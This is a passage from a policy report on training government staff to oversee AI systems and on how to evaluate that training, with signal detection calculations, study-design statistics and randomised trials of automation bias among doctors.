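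People who have never used generative AI may still have experience with other AI systems. Ana could truthfully say she had never used a chatbot, although she had worked from fraud scores every day for five years. The 51 per cent who were new to generative AI were therefore not necessarily new to overseeing AI systems.

After the courses, participants reported more knowledge and confidence, and beginners especially found it easier to imagine practical uses for AI. These gains are encouraging, but confidence can rise without skill. The people who answered may also differ from those who did not. There were only 63 responses after a course for every 100 before one, and people who drop out are unlikely to fill in the final survey. The organisers said in The GovLab's *Launching the Observatory of Public Sector AI* that they would match each person's answers from before and after. This prevents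 a change in who responds from looking like learning, but it leaves out dropouts. Participants also largely chose to take part, so they do not represent the whole government workforce.

Presenting the report in Reboot Democracy, the researchers Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu acknowledge the main gap, which is that training by itself does not reveal whether learning turns into judgment, confidence and permission to use the tools well. They call the effect on everyday work and on services for residents the Observatory's next challenge. The GovLab had earlier announced plans to follow up with participants after three to six months and eventually to compare their answers with agencies' performance data. If the follow-ups cover only tool use, they will still miss oversight. An employee who stops using a tool because it gets cases wrong would look like a failure of the training.

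### New York's pilot

New York State's technology office enrolled 1,200 employees in InnovateUS's courses and gave them AI Pro, a secure assistant built on Google's Gemini model. The employees came from the departments of Labor and Health, the Division of Budget and other agencies, and their jobs ranged from administration to law. According to GovTech's *After Pilot, NYS Expands Staff AI Training to Over 100,000*, 41 per cent had never used generative AI and 87 per cent had no previous training in it.

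By the end they had entered about 170,000 prompts, roughly 140 each. The state reported that overall confidence had risen by 36 per cent and that 90 per cent of participants felt they understood AI better. Three-quarters said AI Pro saved them time, and 86 per cent wanted to keep it. The state then opened the programme to more than 100,000 employees.

Practice with a real tool is an advantage over videos alone, and 140 prompts are enough for most people to run into a few bad answers. But everyone had both the course and the tool, so the results cannot separate their effects. An employee who finds that a chatbot can draft an executive summary in a minute may report more confidence and saved time without having learned much from the course. The published results also cover speed and satisfaction, but not how many errors the staff caught or passed on. Those measures are reasonable for deciding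 whether to buy software licences, but they are little help in deciding who should supervise a system like the one in Ana's office.

### From checking answers to supervising agents

Much of this material assumes that an AI system gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent carries out a series of actions by itself. Nextgov/FCW summarised a webcast on moving "from answers to actions" in which the State Department's product owner for StateChat discussed this shift. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) concludes that a state adopting agents will have to repeat much of the preparation it did for generative AI.

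A course on prompts and hallucinations covers almost none of what Ana would need to know if her office replaced the fraud score with an agent. Suppose the agent looks up addresses, asks claimants for documents, reads the replies and sends letters that suspend payments. Ana can no longer wait for a finished output and check it against the file. She needs to know in advance which actions the agent may take without her approval. She has to read the agent's log and find the step where it mistook a shared house for a fraud ring, because every later step may look sensible. If she stops the agent halfway through a batch, she must find out which letters have already gone out and reverse those suspensions.

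Different parts of a syllabus age at different speeds. A demonstration of a particular product may be out of date within months. Advice on checking a summary lasts longer, and the reasons people stop paying attention to a reliable machine have hardly changed since the first autopilots. The US AI Training Act's two-year maximum between updates is too long for anything about products or permissions. InnovateUS's survey period ran for almost two years, so its "trained" group includes people who learned on the tools of June 2024. A provider can keep its training more current by separating the lasting principles from short demonstrations that are easy to replace, and by inviting people back when their office gives a system new powers.

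InnovateUS is widening its range of courses. The GovLab, one of its parent organisations, announced a series of live classes for autumn 2026 that cover measuring AI's impact and governing it responsibly, as well as using it.

### Who pays, and what they might want

Large employers such as the State Department organise training for their own staff, and students pay for university courses. Charities and companies cover much of the cost of the free courses. Route Fifty's *Government employees need hands-on, standardized AI training* (2024) describes the original InnovateUS AI programme as philanthropically funded. Its supporters include Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, which also supports the Government AI Campus alongside the Rockefeller Foundation. Even a free course takes up working time that the employer pays for. If it takes two hours, 100,000 New York employees will spend 200,000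 hours on it, or about 110 years of full-time work.

Google's role attracts suspicion because it sells AI to governments. New York's trainees practised on a product built on Gemini, and InnovateUS's *Implementing responsible AI in government* describes how Colorado ran the training alongside a pilot of Gemini Advanced. An official who learns on one supplier's product may favour it in the office's next purchase. Funding could also influence what a course leaves out. A supplier gains more from making officials comfortable with AI than from teaching them to reject a weak bid or suspend a system. The concern has some basis outside AI, since a sponsored economics course for American judges appears to have shifted their rulings.

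Worries about funders extend beyond technology companies to foundations. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Fellowship was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation particularly concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress towards those risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that its funders did not control the placements.

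Course providers make a similar case for their independence. InnovateUS consulted more than 100 AI leaders before designing its programme. It says that public-sector professionals created the introductory course and that the course demonstrates a wide variety of platforms. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Responsible AI for Public Sector Legal Professionals* describes the demonstrations in its training for government lawyers as vendor-neutral and non-commercial. InnovateUS's director, Beth Simone Noveck, has called for public servants to have access to several models, and co-wrote an article for Reboot Democracy arguing that public institutions need the people, skills and authority to oversee AI systems in use. Funders can say that they are meeting a need that public budgets have not. Apolitical offers its courses free to public servants in 11 languages, and many of its users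 would otherwise have no training.

Neither the New York nor the Colorado account contains evidence that Google.org's money influenced the choice of Gemini. Colorado's officials said they wanted a statewide tool because employees were already using generative AI on their own. The emphasis on tool use does not prove a funder's influence either, since learners sign up for it and employers want the time savings. But vendor neutrality addresses only the worry about which product officials will prefer. A course can demonstrate five suppliers' chatbots fairly and still not teach how to decide that an office should use none of them. An agency that accepts a sponsored course can fill that gap at modest cost by adding its own session on its own systems, taught by someone whom no supplier pays.

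## How the effect of training is measured

Course providers mostly publish figures on how many people enrolled or how they felt afterwards. An office that wants to know whether a course improved its oversight needs to measure what overseers do and make a comparison that rules out other explanations for any change. Both are harder than they look, because an overseer can catch far more errors after training without having become better at recognising them, and an office can improve after a course for unrelated reasons.

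### Kirkpatrick's four levels

Donald Kirkpatrick, an American management professor, published his four levels of evaluation in 1959 and 1960. The definitions below follow Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2018), and the last column applies them to AI oversight.

| Level | What it covers | A measure for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants found the course engaging and relevant to their jobs | A satisfaction survey |
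| Learning | Whether they gained the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment | A knowledge test, for example on what a fraud score of 91 means |
| Behaviour | Whether they apply it at work | Errors that overseers catch at their desks |
| Results | Whether the organisation gets the outcomes it wanted | Harmful systems that the office corrects or stops |

The definition of learning is loose. Because it includes confidence, a provider could file a survey like InnovateUS's under learning without having tested anybody.

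Each level takes more work to measure than the one before. A satisfaction survey takes five minutes, but to count the errors Ana misses, someone has to re-examine claims whose scores she has already accepted. Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, cite trade figures from the mid-1990s on how often companies measured each level. The companies collected reactions to over 90 per cent of their courses, tested learning on about a third, looked at behaviour on about a tenth and measured results on almost none.

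This matters because the cheap measures only weakly predict the expensive ones. In 1989 Alliger and Janak identified three doubtful assumptions in the scheme: that each level is more informative than the last, that each causes the next, and that scores on all four rise and fall together. The later meta-analysis tested the third assumption using 111 correlations from 34 studies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.08 between reactions and learning, and 0.11 between learning and behaviour at work.

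People's ratings of how much they enjoyed a course were almost unrelated to what they learned (a correlation of 0.02), but their ratings of how useful it would be had a correlation of 0.26 with learning and 0.18 with behaviour at work, although the last figure came from only three studies. Alliger and colleagues suggest that participants who judge a course's usefulness also consider the workplace they are going back to. Ana could get full marks in the test and still call the course useless, because she knows the software will return every claim she clears to the queue. How closely the measures matched the course content also seemed to matter. Across all kinds of measure, the average correlation was 0.16 when both measures in a pair matched it closely and 0.04 when one did not. But most of the measures that did not match closely were reaction surveys, so this partly repeats the finding that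 reactions predict little.

Another critic, Holton, argued in 1996 that the four levels are only a classification, with no causal links between them, according to *Performance Evaluation*. *The New Kirkpatrick Model*, from the scheme's owners, Kirkpatrick Partners, now similarly describes the levels as signals rather than steps, and warns that crediting a single intervention with a result oversimplifies the causes. That is sensible advice for a manager trying to find out why nothing changed, but a government deciding whether to pay for another 100,000 places needs to know what the course itself contributed. The four levels cannot establish that because they do not include a comparison group.

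### Self-rated and tested AI literacy

Confidence surveys are a poor measure of competence in AI literacy, because the two are almost unrelated. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which a total of 2,765 German-speaking adults rated their own AI literacy and took a test. The correlation was 0.055 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16). This estimate is fragile, because all three studies come from one research programme and the largest, which dominates the result, reports a p-value that is inconsistent with its correlation.

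In Taiwan, too, self-ratings were only weakly related to test scores. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked 288 current and trainee teachers to rate themselves and to answer multiple-choice questions set in realistic classroom situations. The correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for less than 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. People usually judge themselves somewhat more accurately. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis covering many kinds of task, found a correlation of 0.32.

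Forty-three of the teachers rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, while another 59 rated themselves poorly despite near-average scores. When Zhang and colleagues split the sample by previous AI training, they found a group that overestimated itself only among the teachers who had been trained. A single survey cannot show that the training caused their overconfidence, but evaluators should be wary of treating confidence as proof that a course worked.

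Satisfaction may explain part of the gap. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (2010), a meta-analysis of education and workplace training, found that people's ratings of their own knowledge were more closely related to their motivation and satisfaction than to what they had learned. Working with AI can also make it harder for people to judge their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with a chatbot's help. They scored about 3 points above a baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

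Self-reports are sometimes informative. Verí reviews a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on how people verify and reflect on AI output. People who scored higher were more accurate when they checked facts with a chatbot. But *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-ratings predicted neither how they handled a chatbot nor how well they did in a science task. Ana's answers would also be less reliable if her job depended on the questionnaire, because she would know which ones to give.

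Knowledge tests are better evidence, but they also have limits. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that someone may know that chatbots invent facts and still miss an invented fact in their own work under time pressure. A general test can also miss what a course taught. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), a study of a US Navy robotics programme, scores on a general AI literacy test did not reflect what participants had learned in training. A multiple-choice test built on job scenarios sometimes better predicted their performance on practical tasks, though the general test better predicted how well they explained their choices.

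Online quizzes have become less informative now that Ana can paste the questions into a chatbot. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calculates how much information is lost. Let p be the chance that someone without the skill passes a question by copying the AI's answer. For people whose ability matches the question's difficulty, the question then provides only (1 − p)/(1 + p) of the information it otherwise would. If p is 0.5, that is a third, so the test needs three times as many questions to be equally precise. If p is 1, everyone can pass and the test measures nothing. Current chatbots can answer almost any question on the basics of AI, so an unsupervised quiz at the end of an introductory course probably measures very little.

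Verí found no validated test for individual overseers of AI agents that covers all the skills they need, from limiting an agent's permissions to checking independently that it did what it reported.

### Why a count of caught errors misleads

Counting the errors an overseer catches is an incomplete measure of behaviour at work, because anyone can catch more errors by rejecting more outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise. It separates sensitivity (how well an overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones) from the threshold (how readily the overseer rejects any output).

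Suppose Ana's office tests her before and after a course on 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right outputs rejected | 9 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Correct decisions | 85 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Ana catches 75 per cent more errors after the course, which would look impressive in an annual report. She also rejects three times as many sound outputs. The formula for sensitivity takes both into account:

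d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that an overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, lower rates become negative and higher rates positive.

Before: z(0.4) − z(0.1) = −0.253 − (−1.282) = 1.03

After: z(0.7) − z(0.3) = 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05

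Someone who cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones has a d′ of 0. Ana's d′ is about 1 both before and after the course, which means that if she compared one wrong output with one right one, she would correctly pick the wrong one about 77 times in 100. Her threshold, however, has changed a lot. Its usual measure, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], falls from 0.77 to 0. A positive c means a leaning towards accepting outputs, so Ana has become more suspicious, though hardly better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

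More suspicion can still be an improvement. Ana now misses three fewer errors and rejects 18 more sound outputs. That is a net benefit if wrongly suspending a payment does more than six times as much harm as wrongly clearing a claim. But the office could have achieved the same result with a memo telling reviewers to give claimants the benefit of the doubt.

An evaluator should also ask what would happen without a reviewer. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. If the office in the example accepted all 100 outputs, it would get 90 right, more than with Ana's review before or after the course. Her review is worthwhile only because some mistakes are worse than others.

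A test with ten errors is too small to measure one person's skill precisely. The 95 per cent margin of error on each of Ana's d′ values is about 0.9 in either direction, so the office needs either many more test cases or the pooled results of many reviewers. A perfect score is also a problem, because z is infinite for a hit rate of 1. To avoid this, evaluators commonly add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of outputs, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.

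A low d′ also doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer is bad at the job. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can only detect cues that reach them in time. Ana's screen, for example, shows a number without reasons. Unfairness is even harder to score, because the evaluator must choose a standard of fairness before calling any output wrong.

Misinformation researchers have often confused suspicion with skill. Bad News is a free browser game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading false stories. Several studies found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis that separated sensitivity from threshold. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. A few later experiments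 found small gains in sensitivity.

The examples used in a course may affect whether learners trust real content afterward. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) discusses the idea that people become suspicious of real images when their training contains only fakes. Its short lessons, which pointed out specific visual flaws, improved detection without reducing trust in real images. The proportion of true items in the test may also affect the result. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised people's trust in true headlines when half the test items were true, but not when most were false.

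Screen design can also move the threshold, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement with the AI do not reveal such a shift. If Ana's office introduces a new screen in the same week as the course, it will not know whether the screen or the course changed her behaviour.

### Which designs can show cause

The cheapest design compares the same people before and after training, but anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the result. The supplier may have improved the model, or the office may have hired more staff. Offices also tend to book courses after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway.

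A test given before and after training can mislead if the second version is easier. Iyengar and colleagues reported one of the most favourable results for the game Bad News in a study of 1,002 people in India, who all rated one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants, but swapped the two sets for about half of them. The improvement disappeared, which suggests that the second set had been easier.

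Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, also swapped the sets when they tested a 30-minute course on recognising AI-generated images. Half of their 32 US intelligence analysts judged set A before the course and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the threshold moved by a small amount that chance could explain. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points in the group that began with the harder images and by about 1 point in the other. The main reported result, a 9-point gain in accuracy, is the difference between these gains and is too high. Their average, about 5 or 6 points, is a better estimate of the effect. Some of that gain may come from practice, because every analyst had judged 40 images before the course. The second test immediately followed the course,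 so it did not measure how much the analysts remembered a month later.

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. If Ana's office draws lots to decide who takes the course, both groups work with the same software during the same months, and any difference between them comes from the course or from chance. The design is weaker when trained staff teach colleagues in the other group what they learned, or when the busiest people drop out of the course. Evaluators handle dropouts by counting everyone in the group they were drawn into, whether or not they attended.

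An EU employer also cannot easily leave half its staff without help, because Article 4 requires measures to support AI literacy. It can give everyone the general briefing and draw lots for the course on the fraud score, to test whether the more expensive course adds anything. Readers of a trial need to check what the researchers randomised. The plan for *Trust or Verify?* (2025) was to train every doctor and randomise only whether the AI's advice contained planted errors. That design measures automation bias but not the effect of training.

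A waiting list makes random assignment easier to accept, because everybody gets the course in the end. Half the staff might attend in January and half in July, but the comparison then ends in July, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts a year. People on the waiting list may also put off changing how they work, which makes the course look more effective than it is, or read up on the subject in advance, which makes it look less effective.

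In a staggered rollout, offices start training at different times, in random order. This suits a government that cannot train everyone at once. But most offices are untrained in the early months and trained in the later ones, so if the supplier improves the software in the autumn, a simple comparison of results with and without training would wrongly attribute some of the improvement to the course. Analysts therefore have to compare offices within the same month, and they usually have to assume that outside changes affect all offices alike. They can also underestimate a course whose benefits take half a year to appear, because the last offices to start will have only a few weeks of results.

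When evaluators cannot assign training at random, they can match participants with similar colleagues who did not attend. *Science-based Self Evaluation of Learning at the World Bank* (Lockheed, 2006) describes this method. Its weakness is that people who volunteer for training may be more motivated than their colleagues in ways that do not appear in personnel files.

### Why whole offices need random assignment

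Randomly assigning individuals to training can show whether a course helps an overseer such as Ana recognise wrong scores, but it is a poor way to find out whether training changes her institution. If her manager takes the course and orders a better screen, Ana's untrained colleagues get it too. Both groups then improve, and comparing them shows no effect where the training helped most. The same problem arises if the office withdraws a system, because it does so for everybody. To detect such effects, researchers have to randomly choose some offices, train their overseers and managers, and leave the other offices untrained.

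This makes a study much less precise for its size. People in the same office share a manager, software and caseload, so their results tend to be alike, and a tenth person from one office adds less information than a first person from another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. It is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if their results are identical. With m people in each office, the design effect is:

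1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. For 200 staff in 20 offices of 10, with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the staff provide as much information as 200/2.8, or about 71, independent people. An analyst who ignored the design effect would make the margin of error about 40 per cent too small and might report a chance difference as an effect of the training.

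Adding more people to each office adds little information. With 50 staff in each of the 20 offices, the study has 1,000 participants but is only as informative as a study of about 93 independent people. That figure cannexceed 20/0.2, or 100, however large the offices are. Spreading the original 200 people over 40 offices of five raises it from 71 to 111, but the researchers have to recruit another 20 offices.

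When an outcome is measured for a whole office, such as whether it stopped a harmful system, a study of 20 offices has only 20 observations. Suppose 5 of the 10 trained offices stop a system and only 2 of the 10 untrained ones do. Even if training had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three. A convincing study of institutional results may therefore need dozens or hundreds of offices, which usually only a national government or a large company can supply.

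### Measuring what the institution does

Many offices already keep records that an evaluator could use, but staff and managers can improve most of the numbers in them without improving oversight.

| Measure | How an office can game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reject outputs at random, or only where nobody will object | Have a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs |
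| Incident reports | Discourage reports to look safe, or file trivial ones to look vigilant | Compare them with complaints, appeals and court cases |
| Completed risk assessments | Copy an old assessment, or choose answers that put the system in a low-risk category | Have an outsider repeat a sample, and count the assessments that led to a change |
| Systems withdrawn | Retire software that nobody used, or relaunch the same system under a new name | Check how many people the system affected and what replaced it |

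Incident reports often rise after good training, because staff learn what to report, but they also rise when a system gets worse, so even accurate counts can be ambiguous. An evaluator should therefore state before the course which changes would count as success. For Ana's office, a sensible prediction would be that reports will rise in the first few months and that the time between the first report of a fault and its correction will fall.

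Withdrawals are especially hard to interpret because they are rare. An office that buys carelessly can withdraw three harmful systems and look more responsible than a careful office that never had one to withdraw. Evaluators who also count refused purchases and corrected systems give credit for earlier action and have more events to compare.

The second review of a random sample is the most valuable check in the table. Without it, the office learns about Ana's mistakes mainly from claimants who appeal, and it may wrongly count the other files as correct. The sample has to include claims on which she accepted the score, since those contain the errors she missed. The second reviewer should not see her decision, because they could defer to it in the same way that automation bias leads people to defer to a machine.

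Planting known errors in the ordinary queue is quicker and measures the hit rate directly, under real time pressure. The office can combine this rate with the false-alarm rate from the sample to calculate d′ at work. The planted claims must look like real ones, and the software must block any letter or payment change that follows from them. Managers must not know which claims are planted, because a manager whose bonus depends on the result has a reason to warn the team.

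## Whether training helps people catch AI errors

Some training does make people better at telling right AI outputs from wrong ones, but the evidence comes mainly from short experiments on narrow tasks. The lessons that worked showed learners specific errors and gave them examples to study. General explanations of how AI works have a poorer record. The best-known trials found that doctors in Pakistan who had already taken an AI course still followed wrong advice, but these trials did not test whether the course helped.

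### Three trials with trained doctors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran three randomised trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Experts marked the answers against a rubric, which in the first two trials covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the doctor's proposed next steps.

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 physicians. All had at least ten hours of training in using a language model, writing prompts and evaluating the answers, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources, and the other had only conventional resources. Both had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Among the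 58 who finished, doctors with ChatGPT scored 71.4 per cent and the others 42.6 per cent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The doctors with ChatGPT saved no measurable time. ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could use it, so they presumably left some good advice unread or overruled it.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had run a similar trial with 50 American doctors, who received no such course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that their median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The Americans therefore achieved about an eighth of the gain they would have made by matching the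 model, while the Pakistani doctors achieved about 70 per cent of theirs (27.5 of 39 points). Training may be part of the reason, but the Pakistani doctors also started from a much lower score, and people who find a case hard have more reason to copy the model's answer. Copying is a good strategy when the model is usually right, so the Pakistani trial is weak evidence about oversight.

The second trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how 44 doctors responded to wrong advice. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Between June and August 2025, they diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got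 recommendations with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

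The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, and in three of them both groups saw the same sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points, which is a better guide to the effect of one wrong recommendation.

### What the trials leave open

None of the three trials randomised the training. Everyone in the second trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but not that the course did nothing. Untrained doctors might have lost more than 14 points, fewer, or the same number. To measure the course's effect, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each given either sound or flawed advice. If the planted errors caused untrained doctors to lose 25 points and trained doctors to lose 14, the course would have prevented a loss of 11 points.

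The second trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show that half-wrong advice is worse than none. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a seminar abstract, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had ChatGPT's unaltered advice. Doctors without ChatGPT in the first trial scored 42.6 per cent, far below the 73.3 per cent scored by doctors with flawed advice in the second. The two trials used different doctors, so this comparison is only suggestive.

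In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect resembles the ordinary harm of wrong information. (Rodman also worked on the American trial.) A doctor who reads a mistaken laboratory report will probably make a worse diagnosis too, and nobody would call that automation bias. To test whether doctors defer more to machines than to people, a trial would have to give some doctors the same wrong advice under a colleague's name.

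The wrong diagnoses are just as harmful if the objection is right, but it affects what a course should teach. If doctors defer to machines in particular, it makes sense to teach them about that tendency. If any plausible falsehood would mislead them, they may need more medical knowledge or a second source to check against.

Knowledge of the field seems to protect people, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. When it was right, the two groups did almost equally well. A small simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated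 Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that senior radiology residents were much less susceptible than junior ones. An AI course cannot give people years of experience reading mammograms. These studies also did not assign experience at random, so other differences between junior and senior doctors may have contributed.

### A traffic light for AI advice

The third trial kept the training constant and changed what doctors saw. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained planted errors, this time for everyone. One group also received a behavioural nudge, a prompt meant to steer attention without restricting choices.

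The nudge showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. For each case, it also showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from the average rating of three language models from different families. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be very small or as large as the loss in the second trial.

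Since every participant had training, the result suggests that a better screen can help people who have already taken a course. It does not show which part of the nudge helped. The traffic light directed doctors' attention, but it also gave them three further opinions on each recommendation.

The traffic light may work better on planted errors than on errors that models make themselves. The researchers altered the advice by hand, so another model had a good chance of detecting that it did not fit the case. If ChatGPT makes its own mistake because a disease is rare or the published guidance is out of date, the other three models may make the same mistake and show a green light. A hospital would need to test the traffic light on real model errors before relying on it.

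### Short lessons on how AI works

Experiments that randomise the lesson itself test training more directly. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) assigned Estonian students in their final year of school to read one of two texts. The AI literacy text explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of mistakes. The control text contained only a general introduction. The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong, and students could accept each one or reject it and solve the puzzle themselves.

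The published averages make it possible to calculate sensitivity and threshold in the same way as for Ana's scores.

| | Control text | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Students who read the AI literacy text rejected almost twice as many correct recommendations as the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also rejected slightly more incorrect ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The text made students more suspicious and, if anything, less accurate. Yet they felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so the lesson would have looked successful in a satisfaction survey.

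The experiment included only 36 students, too few to settle the matter, and those who read the AI literacy text spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had read the text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from only one group. They cite earlier experiments with better results. In one, by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In another, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. A warning like Chiang and Yin's may be more useful than a general one because it gives people a reason to distrust some outputs more than others.

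Longer lessons can change habits even when they do little to improve sensitivity. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* compared French pupils aged 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with pupils who did not. The workshop covered how chatbots fail, and the pupils practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

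The workshop group accepted 51.5 per cent of these incomplete prompts, against 66.7 per cent in the control group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the control group. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot had answered correctly. But their final scores averaged only 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3 for the control group, and the difference in sensitivity to incomplete prompts (0.53 against 0.28) could be due to chance.

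The workshop may have taught pupils to act on doubts they already had. That would be worth teaching Ana, who can suspect a score is wrong and still let it through. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and the analysis left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

A lecture followed by practice also does not guarantee that people will catch AI errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case with a chatbot. They still did not reliably recognise when the chatbot had helped their reasoning and when it had harmed it.

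### Examples, feedback and known failures

The clearest gain in sensitivity came from the short, example-based course on AI-generated images that Kamali and colleagues tested on intelligence analysts. The analysts saw 50 such images with the telltale flaws marked. They also saw seven real photographs with ordinary defects, such as compression, to teach them not to treat every flaw as proof of a fake.

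The two groups' gains averaged about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 points on real ones, so the analysts mainly became better at spotting fakes, without mistaking more real photographs for fakes. The paper attributes most of the improvement to real images, but this claim rests on the same subtraction that inflated its main result. Analysts with no digital forensics experience gained 9 points on average and those with more than a year gained 2, though each subgroup had only about ten people.

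Other image studies suggest that the examples mattered. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which a written checklist of visual flaws, without pictures, produced no significant improvement. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* found that a lesson on how image generators work did not help people detect their output. Ten practice images with feedback did not help either, though ten may be too few. Spotting an artificial photograph is also a different task from spotting a wrong diagnosis or fraud score, so these results support a teaching method more than any particular course for overseers.

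Longer practice can improve people's judgment of an AI system's answers. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people repeatedly judged whether an AI system was right while they saw how confident it was. With practice, they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones in all four versions of the experiment, even when the researchers had distorted or inverted the confidence ratings. People can evidently learn that when a particular system says it is "90 per cent sure", it may well be wrong. That skill may be useless with another system, or with the same one after an update.

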